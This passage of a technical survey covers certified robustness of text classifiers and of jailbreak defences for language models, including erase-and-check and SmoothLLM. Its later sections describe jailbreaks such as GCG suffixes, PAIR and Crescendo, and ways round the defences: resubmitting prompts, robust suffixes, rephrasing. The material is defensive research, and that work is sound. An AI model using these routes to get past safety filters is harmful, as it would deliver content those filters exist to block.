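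| Data | Clean accuracy | Exact, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | Under attack, two edits | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

LipsLev's figures stay below the exact ones, so there is no sign of false certificates in the totals, though a few could go unnoticed. The Fake-News results cover only 50 texts. LipsLev needs one run of the network, which takes 0.0097 seconds for a news item, compared with 29 seconds for checking every text. The paper describes the speed-up as four to seven orders of magnitude, but its measured times give speed-ups of about 900 to 140,000 times.

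The constraint greatly lowers clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% on SST-2, but its constants ranged from 129 to 2,850 and it received no certificates. Always predicting the more common label would score 55.7%.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since changing one letter turns "now worth watching" into "not worth watching". Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts are easier to certify, which they attribute to a single character mattering less. The method still can't certify transformers, because they usually read tokens instead of characters, so one typo can change how a whole word splits into tokens, and because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

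## Certifying text classifiers by randomly deleting or replacing words

The methods in this section mask, replace or delete random words in many copies of a text, classify each copy and return the most frequent class. They do this because a defender cannot add Gaussian noise to words. The majority vote uses only the classifier's outputs, so it avoids the loose bounds that make transformers hard to certify by analyzing their internal computations. These methods can certify pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

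### How many votes a changed word can reach

Suppose a text has n words, and each copy keeps k of them at random and masks the rest. An attacker then changes d words. Copies that keep none of these d words look the same as before the attack, so their votes cannot change. The share of copies that keep at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. At worst, all of these copies voted for the leading class and now vote for one rival. If the leading class had a vote share of p, it therefore keeps its majority as long as

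p − Δ > 1/2

With 20 words and 4 kept, there are 4,845 possible copies:

| Words changed | Copies without a changed word | Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 0.200 | above 0.700 |
| 2 | 3,060 | 0.368 | above 0.868 |
| 3 | 2,380 | 0.509 | no share is enough |

With three changed words, even a unanimous vote could fall to 49.1%. Keeping only two words per copy lowers Δ for three changes to 0.284, so a vote share above 78.4% is enough for a certificate, but the classifier must then label the text from only two words. The certificate covers every choice of which words to change and every replacement, including misspellings and words with the opposite meaning.

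A defender could classify all 4,845 copies in this example. A 200-word text with 20 words kept has about 10^27 copies, which is too many to classify, so practical systems estimate p from a sample and use a lower confidence bound, as with Gaussian noise.

### Masking without a list of synonyms

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this argument to RoBERTa. Its method, RanMASK, needs no list of permitted substitutes. BERT and RoBERTa suit it well because they learned language by predicting masked words. RanMASK trains them further on masked texts from the task.

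Zeng and colleagues also tighten the condition. Some copies that contain a changed word already voted against the leading class, so the attacker gains nothing from them. Let β be the share that voted for the leading class among copies that contain a changed word. The condition then becomes p − βΔ > 1/2. This condition is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. RanMASK replaces β with p, its average over random positions, but an attacker can choose the positions where β is highest.

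The approximation can fail, for example, on a 20-word review when each copy keeps 4 words. If the classifier labels every copy that contains "excellent" positive, along with 60% of the others, the positive share is 20% + 48% = 68%. The approximation gives 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544 and certifies one change. But an attacker who replaces "excellent" could turn all the copies that contained it negative, which leaves 48% positive and changes the answer. The plain condition correctly does not certify the change.

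The published procedure has another error that makes its radii one word too large. It raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. The results on the film-review sentences of SST-2 include a radius of 1 when only 20% of the words are masked. A changed word then appears in 80% of the copies, so no vote could satisfy the condition for even one change.

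The table shows the published median radii and the same radii less one. AG News sorts short news items into four topics.

| Words masked | AG News: accuracy | AG News: radius, published / less one | SST-2: accuracy | SST-2: radius, published / less one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 / 0 | 91.2% | 1 / 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 / 1 | 84.3% | 1 / 0 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 / 2 | 81.4% | 2 / 1 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 / 4 | 49.6% | none |
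| 95% | 85.8% | 5 / 4 | not reported | not reported |

The approximation of β may also inflate the remaining radii, but the method clearly certifies a few arbitrary word changes on AG News. A later team reran it with 95% masking and reported a median radius of 4 and an accuracy of 88.9%.

### Sampling synonyms from a fixed list

SAFER, the earlier system by Ye and colleagues, assumes that the attacker may replace any number of words, but only with listed synonyms, which are words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The defender gives each word a second, longer list of up to K of the closest words that a chain of synonyms connects to it. The defender then builds each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random entry from this longer list.

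If an attacker replaces "good" with "great", the copies draw from the list for "great" instead. The certificate depends on how much the two lists overlap. Suppose an attacker can replace ten words, and for each one the old and new lists share 98% of their entries. The copies before and after the attack can then be paired so that the two copies are identical in at least 0.98^10, or 81.7%, of the pairs. The attack can shift at most 18.3% of the votes, so a prediction with more than 68.3% of the votes is safe. With an overlap of 90%, up to 65% of the votes could shift, and no certificate would be possible. Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter bound follows from the vote shares alone.

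When a chain of synonyms connects fewer than K words, all of them have the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. A larger K makes this more common, but it also allows the copies to differ more in meaning from the original. The table shows both effects for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
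| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

At K = 1,000 almost every correct answer has a certificate, but a third of the answers are wrong. Jia and colleagues ran into the same problem when they considered merging neighbouring words.

With K = 100, the network's certified accuracy is only slightly higher than the 79.7% that interval training reaches on the same synonym lists. The larger gain comes from switching to BERT, which interval methods could not handle. SAFER certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews with BERT. An undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 91%, which fell to 20.1% under attack. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network reached only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval training.

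### Why random deletion covers insertions

Neither of these certificates holds if an attacker inserts even one word. Masking preserves a text's length, so a masked copy of a 21-word text never matches a masked copy of the 20-word original. If the defender deletes words instead of masking them, copies of the two texts can be identical.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability q. The proof starts from the longest common subsequence of the original and attacked texts, the longest sequence that can be obtained from both by deleting elements. Every copy that contains only elements of this subsequence can arise from both texts, with probabilities that differ by a known factor if the texts differ in length. For r edits, this gives the lowest vote share that the leading class can have after the attack. The last column shows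 how many edits can be certified for two classes when q = 0.9 and the leading class has a vote share of p = 0.95.

| What the attacker may do | Lowest vote share after r edits | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| only insert | p × q^r | 6 |
| only delete | 1 − (1 − p)/q^r | 21 |
| insert, delete and substitute | p − (1 − q^r) | 5 |

If an attacker inserts r elements, random deletion removes all of them with probability q^r, leaving an ordinary copy of the original. The leading class keeps at least its old share of these copies. An attacker's deletions do less damage because the defender's random deletions had already removed those elements from most copies. Substitutions are the worst case. The last formula is the ablation certificate with 1 − q^r in place of Δ.

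RS-Del was built for malware detection, where an attacker can easily add bytes to a file. Huang and colleagues applied it to MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Certified accuracy was 91% for up to 128 edited bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, which is close to the maximum of 138 at that deletion rate but only about 0.06% of a typical file. On a second dataset, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

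The defender can also require fewer votes to flag a file than to clear it, since attackers rarely want a harmless program flagged. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

### Edit distance for ordinary text

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extended the deletion certificate to more than two classes and tested it on text with RoBERTa. They trained the model on texts with deleted words and certified each text using 4,000 copies with randomly deleted words, at 95% confidence rather than the 99.9% usual for images. Two of the test datasets, LUN and SatNews, are collections of reliable and unreliable news. The certified radii are measured in word insertions, deletions and substitutions.

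| Data | Average words | Undefended accuracy | 90% deleted: accuracy, median radius | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

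These results are much stronger than those of LipsLev, the Lipschitz method in the previous section. The two cannot be compared directly, though, because LipsLev counts character edits, and one word edit may change many characters.

The vote also helps against attacks that exceed the certified radius. TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms, reduced an undefended RoBERTa to 8.0% accuracy on IMDB but left the deletion-based classifier at 54.0%. The 54.0% may overstate the classifier's robustness, because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took longer than ten minutes.

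### Separate certificates for four operations

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, chose a different kind of noise for each of four edits:

- For substitutions, the defender samples synonyms and favours the closest ones, whereas SAFER gives all listed words the same chance.
- For reordering, the defender shuffles words within random groups. The certificate limits the total number of places by which all words move.
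- For insertions, the defender shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors.
- For deletions, the defender shuffles the text and blanks out random word vectors.

The noise on word vectors requires access to the model's first layer, so Text-CRS is not a black-box method in the strict sense. With BERT and the lowest noise level, Zhang and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

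| Data | Undefended accuracy | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The table in *Text-CRS* gives no radius, so these figures probably count every correct answer with a radius above zero. The paper also claims an average improvement of 64 percentage points over SAFER under five attacks, but this average scores SAFER as 0% on the four attacks that do not substitute words. On the substitution attack, which both methods cover, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

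The insertion certificate is hard to translate into a number of words because it limits how far an inserted word's vector may lie from that of the word it displaces. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a radius of 2, BERT withstands about 53% of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those from its fifty nearest.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that Text-CRS certifies no edit distance for texts longer than two words. Its formula for reordering can certify at most n places of total movement in an n-word text. Inserting a word at the start moves the n − 1 other words by one place each and counts as moving the new word by n − 1 places. The total is 2(n − 1), which exceeds n whenever n is above 2. The formula is pessimistic, though, because after a complete shuffle the vote no longer depends on the original order. A better analysis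 could therefore allow insertions anywhere and leave only the limit on word vectors.

### How much meaning survives

The main objection to these methods is that hiding enough words to certify a text also hides its meaning. Even with a unanimous vote, certifying r arbitrary changes requires q^r to exceed 1/2, where q is the fraction of words deleted. That means deleting more than 50% of the words for one change, 87% for five and 93% for ten.

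The loss of accuracy depends mostly on the task and the length of the text. With 95% of the words deleted, a spam message of 228 words has about 11 left, and accuracy hardly falls. With 99% deleted, an AG News item usually has none left, and accuracy drops to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics. Accuracy falls more on film reviews than on spam or news of similar length, because a review's label can depend on a few words. If "love" is the only positive word in a sentence, most masked copies lose it once the masking rate passes 50%. This is why Zeng and colleagues could not train a useful classifier on SST-2 with 90% masking.

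Part of this loss is unavoidable because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", the example Huang and colleagues give in *RS-Del*. A sentence whose label depends on one word should not receive a certificate against arbitrary word changes. SAFER avoids this problem by allowing only substitutes from a list, provided they preserve the meaning.

Accuracy also depends on how the defender hides the words. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy was 85.6% with 95% of the words deleted, but 50.0%, no better than guessing, with 95% masked. Both versions show the same number of real words and both models had trained on such texts, so the long runs of masks probably caused the difference. Random replacement can reduce accuracy even more, because it adds misleading words. When Delattre and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% and 50% of the text given to their image-and-text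 classifier with random tokens, its accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7%, 32.4% and 3.8%. Its accuracy was 88.8% when they replaced half of the tokens that an attacker might have appended and left the rest of the text unchanged.

Another response is to have a language model fill in the missing words before classification. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) prompts the model under test to do this itself, without any training. The certificate stays valid, as with image denoisers, but the paper notes that at high masking rates too few words remain to recover the meaning. A follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), therefore fills the gaps at low rates and removes the masks at high ones. Certifying even one arbitrary change takes a masking rate above 50%, so filling works best at the low rates that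 are least useful for certificates.

*MaskPure* (2024) also masks and refills words, but its results on AG News show no advantage over RanMASK. Its accuracy was 94.0% at a masking rate of 60%, compared with 95.7% for RanMASK, and 93.1% at 70%, compared with 94.5%. The paper emphasises that MaskPure at a rate of 10% matches RanMASK at 40%, with a median radius of 1 for both, but by the ablation argument neither rate can certify a single change.

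### Matching the deletion rate to the length

Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so using one deletion rate for all texts gives some of them a smaller certified radius than they could have. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that roughly the same number of words remains in each. At a 90% rate, an average IMDB review of 231 words keeps about 23. Keeping 23 words of a 1,000-word review means deleting 97.7% of them, which raises the highest possible radius from 6 to nearly 30.

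A deletion rate that depends on text length needs a new proof, because inserting a word changes the length and therefore the chance that every other word survives. A copy that can arise from both the original and the altered text therefore has a different probability under each. Huang and colleagues group the copies by length and find the distribution of votes among them that is least favorable to the leading class. An extended version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best deletion rate for each group.

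Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over four datasets, while clean accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points. The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit multiplies the number of covered texts by about a million to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

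*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank texts, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines it with substituting similar words to certify large language models.

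## Certificates for language models against harmful prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but altered prompts called jailbreaks can still make them comply. This section covers defences designed to guarantee that a limited alteration cannot turn a refused request into an accepted one. They work by checking every way to undo an alteration or by taking a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt, both of which are methods from earlier sections.

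### What can be proved about generated text

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Chatbots also usually draw each token at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A proof that the answer stays the same word for word would therefore fail even without an attack. Voting on whole answers does not work either, because hardly any two match.

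Certificates for language models usually concern a yes-or-no property. They can certify that a filter flags the prompt as harmful before the model answers it, or they can certify the label, such as "refusal" or "compliance", that a judge (usually a second language model) gives to the answer. Both approaches turn the task into text classification with two classes.

Such a certificate covers only the label given to a single request, and that label may be wrong. A proof that a system blocks a request with up to 20 added tokens does not cover a rewording of that request. A system that refuses everything would have a perfect certified detection rate, so these rates mean little without the error rate on harmless prompts.

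Certifying a detector of harmful prompts is easier than certifying an ordinary classifier in one respect. As in malware detection, attackers rarely want a harmless input flagged, so the proof only has to show that they can't make a harmful prompt pass as harmless.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use this one-sidedness in a procedure called erase-and-check. Its simplest version covers attackers who add up to d tokens to the end of a prompt:

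1. Run a safety filter on the prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens to it. Erasing those tokens gives back P, so P is one of the versions the procedure checks. The filter flags P, and one flagged version is enough for the procedure to label the whole prompt harmful. The guarantee holds regardless of which tokens the attacker added or how the attacker found them.

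The certified detection rate is therefore the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter recognises, for every d. A majority vote over the same versions would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues show that it could certify against at most d/2 added tokens, because the attacker may control every version that still contains part of the suffix.

"Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting" tests two filters on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a chatbot instructed to label prompts, recognised 92% of the requests as harmful. Its answers vary from run to run, so this figure is an average probability estimated from 60,000 samples. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognised all 120 requests held out for testing. If new requests resemble these, its true miss rate is below 2.5% with 95% confidence.

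The erasing matters because the filter alone is easy to evade. In one test, an automated attack called GCG reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens.

The same proof works when the attacker inserts tokens elsewhere, as long as the procedure tries every possible erasure. The table gives the number of versions to check for a 36-token prompt, about the length of an average AdvBench request with a 20-token suffix.

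| Where the attacker adds up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| at the end | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | 531 |
| at any positions, separately | about 55 billion |

When the erased tokens could be scattered through the prompt, DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds to check a harmless prompt with up to two tokens erased, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six. Kumar and colleagues therefore stopped at six. When the erased tokens formed a single block of up to 30, the check took 0.3 seconds.

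### False alarms

Each additional version of a prompt that the filter checks gives it another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. When the procedure erased suffixes of up to 20 tokens, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 passed fewer harmless prompts when the procedure also erased blocks in the middle, and the researchers tested it only with blocks of up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT still passed 118 of 120 harmless prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included partly erased harmless prompts.

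The harmless prompts in this test were easy to tell from the harmful ones. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, and a typical one is a question about the life of Marie Curie. The harmful ones are direct requests for things like bomb-making instructions. False alarms are likely to be more common for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and the guarantee makes some of them unavoidable. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I make a bomb shelter", because the second prompt is the first with a short suffix. Any system with the same certificate would have to do the same.

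The proof also treats a prompt as a list of tokens, whereas users send text. If the end of a request and the start of a suffix merge into a single token, erasing whole tokens may never restore the exact request. A defender could avoid this by erasing characters instead of tokens, but this would require more checks.

### SmoothLLM's bound

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the language model directly instead of putting a filter in front of it. The method makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a share q of the characters in each copy with random ones, and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

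The method resembles randomized smoothing, but its guarantee has a different basis. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits how much any allowed change to a given input could alter the vote on it. Robey and colleagues instead calculate the chance that random character replacements will break a suffix that already works. To do this, they have to assume how fragile the suffix is. They call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters have changed, and succeeds otherwise.

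Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the defender picks M positions at random. The probability that exactly i of these positions fall in the suffix is

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

A random replacement occasionally equals the old character, which happens one time in 100 with an alphabet of 100 characters. Together, these two facts give the probability α that at least k characters of the suffix really change, so that the copy no longer works as a jailbreak. The system gives a safe answer if this happens in at least half of the N copies:

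P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 to N

The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) where it should have C(s, i). With the numbers below, the printed formula's probabilities would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1.

In tests on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With q = 10%, the defender replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. The table shows the corrected formula's results for ten copies.

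| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy is safe (α) | The vote is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | above 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends almost entirely on k, the number of character changes needed to make an attack suffix fail, which a defender cannot determine from the prompt. If an attacker finds a suffix that survives a few more changes, the majority vote favors the attack. SmoothLLM therefore has no certified radius or perturbation set. Its bound covers only suffixes that are fragile enough, and there is no proof that every suffix of a given length is.

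The bound also applies only to a single submission. At k = 8, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has about a 65% chance of getting past the defense at least once, because the defender draws new random characters each time.

In tests by Robey and colleagues, SmoothLLM did well as an empirical defence. With more than six copies of each prompt, it reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole request, on Vicuna and GPT-4. An attack aimed at a simplified version of SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary GCG. Replacing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

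To avoid this loss, the paper proposes a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt unless every altered copy is jailbroken. The bound does not apply to this variant, because a fragile suffix fails on the altered copies and the system then answers the original prompt, on which the suffix works.

### Fitting the assumption to data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and changed more and more characters. Success rates fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the fitted curve was

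success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

Because of the constant 0.013, no number of changes stops the attack completely, and the original assumption fails for every k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow exceptions. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed. The chance that one copy is safe is then at least

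α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k replaced positions fall in the suffix)

and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants a 95% chance of a safe answer and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve falls below 0.05 after six changes, so k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, this makes α at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, for which the formula gives a chance of more than 99.99%, though two copies would be enough to meet the 95% target.

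This high figure depends on an assumption that the data do not support. The curve is an average over many attacked prompts, but the vote formula requires a value of ε that holds for each suffix. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is again 0.05, but adding copies does not help against the suffixes that survive, so the overall chance of a safe answer stays at about 95%.

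Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, and they note that the curve must be refitted for every model, attack and type of replacement. PAIR's success rate, for example, falls more slowly and levels off higher than GCG's. The method can predict how well SmoothLLM will do against attacks like those already measured, but not against new kinds of attack, which a certificate is supposed to cover.

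### The worst case for a vote over texts

A certificate that assumes nothing about the attack has to account for the worst possible model behind the vote. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the search for that model as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing items by weight and value.

The items are all the altered copies that the defender's random changes could produce. Each copy has one probability of being produced from the original prompt and another of being produced from the attacked prompt. If the measured vote puts the total probability of the flagged copies at 60% or more under the original prompt, the worst case is the set of flagged copies that meets this condition with the lowest total probability under the attacked prompt.

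Suppose there are only three possible copies, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the original prompt and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the attacked one, and the filter flags a copy of the original prompt with probability 0.6. If the filter may flag the same copy only part of the time, the worst case is that it always flags the first copy and flags the second a third of the time. The probability of flagging after the attack is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Finding this worst case is a fractional knapsack problem, and its solution follows the same principle as the proof for Gaussian noise. If the filter always gives the same yes or no for a given copy, the worst case is that it flags the first two copies, and the probability after the attack is 0.5. This 0–1 version gives a better bound, but with real prompts each copy is so improbable that the two bounds are nearly equal.

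Chen and colleagues solved both versions for two ways of randomly changing tokens. Using full access to the models, they also attacked deterministic defences, which make no random changes. Most configurations they tested had nearly 0% robustness. Because this figure comes from attacks, it is an upper bound on the configurations' true robustness.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger certified radii for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides a random part of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and chooses between refusal and compliance by vote. It never hides the system prompt or the chat template, which the attacker cannot change. The team also trained the model to recognise harmful requests from the remaining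 tokens.

By the ablation argument of the previous section, a vote share of p is safe only if p > Δ + 1/2, where Δ is the share of copies that contain a changed token. The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem states a weaker one, which for two classes amounts to p > Δ. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and 90% of the copies lead to a refusal. One changed token appears in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case all of these switch to compliance. Only 20% of the copies still lead to a refusal, but the theorem's condition certifies the change because 0.9 > 0.7.

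The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radii that either condition could give for a prompt of any length, even if all 100,000 sampled copies gave the same result. Radii are measured in replaced tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Maximum, stated condition | Maximum, correct condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
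| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 90 | 6 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 26 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 1 | 4 | 0 |

At the recommended setting of 70%, the method cannot certify even one replaced token. The reported median radius of 8 is too high even for the mistaken condition, and another table gives an average of 14.6 for the same setting. That table also lists a different radius for each attack, although the certificate for a given prompt should not depend on the attack. A radius of 14.6 would also be implausible for short requests. AdvBench requests average 16 tokens, so an attacker with that many replacements could turn one into a harmless question, and the certificate would guarantee that the model refuses it.

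Cheng and colleagues call their certificate deterministic, but it is probabilistic because they estimate the vote from 100,000 random copies with 99.9% confidence. They could have counted every possible copy for short prompts, because a 16-token request with 11 tokens kept has only 4,368. Adding a 20-token suffix and keeping 25 tokens raises the number to about 600 million.

Another reason the guarantee does not cover the suffix is that its proof compares prompts of equal length, so it applies only to replacements, even though the paper lists insertions and deletions among the permitted changes.

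The attack results are separate from these problems. GCG succeeded on 84.2% of prompts against the undefended model and on 1.2% when the defence was set at 70%. For two other attacks, the rates fell from 68.9% to 0.8% and from 72.1% to 1.5%. These rates suggest that the training and the vote help against known attacks, but they are not evidence for the certified radii.

### Conversations with several turns

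An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. If each turn is safe with probability at least p, regardless of what happened in earlier turns, then all T turns of a conversation are safe with probability at least p^T. For p = 0.95, this lower bound is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this product in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. Their attacker may change up to five characters of a given message in each turn, roughly one or two tokens in English. The table shows their results for four of six models. The last two columns give the share of 100 test conversations in which every answer was safe. In the escalating conversations, prepared messages lead step by step to a harmful request.

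| Model | Turns | Plain product | Reported bound | Safe with random edits | Safe when escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 44% | 55% | 88% | 78% |
| | 10 | 20% | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 42% | 51% | 85% | 74% |
| | 10 | 18% | 28% | 70% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 5 | 29% | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| | 10 | 8% | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 5 | 22% | 28% | 58% | 46% |
| | 10 | 5% | 8% | 40% | 30% |

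The argument for the plain product is sound, but it needs the lowest safety probability over all allowed edits. Liu and colleagues instead try 100 random edits and use the share of safe answers. A 50-character message has more than 10^16 versions with five replaced characters, and an attacker would look for the few that work. The numbers in the table are therefore estimates of how the models handle random typing errors. Even a much larger sample would not make them lower bounds against an attacker, because an average over random edits does not limit how bad the worst edit can be.

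The proposed improvement uses a number β, defined as the lowest probability that a turn stays safe and also leaves the conversation at a sufficient distance from unsafe states. This β cannot be larger than p, because staying safe and keeping a distance is never more likely than just staying safe. Yet the paper says that β^T improves on p^T when β is larger than p. For Llama 2, it uses p = 0.78 and β = 0.79, which is possible only because both are estimates.

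The researchers also group similar conversation states and bound each group separately. This can help if an attacker cannot reach the least safe group. Otherwise the attacker can move to that group and stay there, and the bound is hardly better than the plain product.

The test conversations were safe more often than the reported bounds, but this only weakly supports the bounds because the edits were random and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, their prepared messages are a weaker attack than Crescendo, the method they imitate. They cite near-perfect success for the original Crescendo against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. That success does not contradict their bounds, because Crescendo writes new messages instead of changing five characters in given ones.

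### How long real attacks are

GCG suffixes of 20 tokens are longer than the average AdvBench request. In the SmoothLLM experiments, they made up more than half of the characters in the prompt. Erase-and-check has a valid proof for suffixes of this length, and it remained practical at up to 30 tokens. A certificate for five edited characters per turn or a handful of replaced tokens would cover only a small part of such a suffix. An attacker can also write a longer suffix, since a harmful prompt doesn't have to be short or look natural.

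Many attacks do not add anything to the original request. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 attack methods. Eight work on individual tokens, three combine this with changes to the whole prompt, and the other 23 work only on the whole prompt, for instance by rephrasing the request or spreading it over a conversation. Erasing tokens from a rephrased request does not bring back the original, so the original's certificate no longer applies. The system then catches the prompt only if the filter recognises the new wording.
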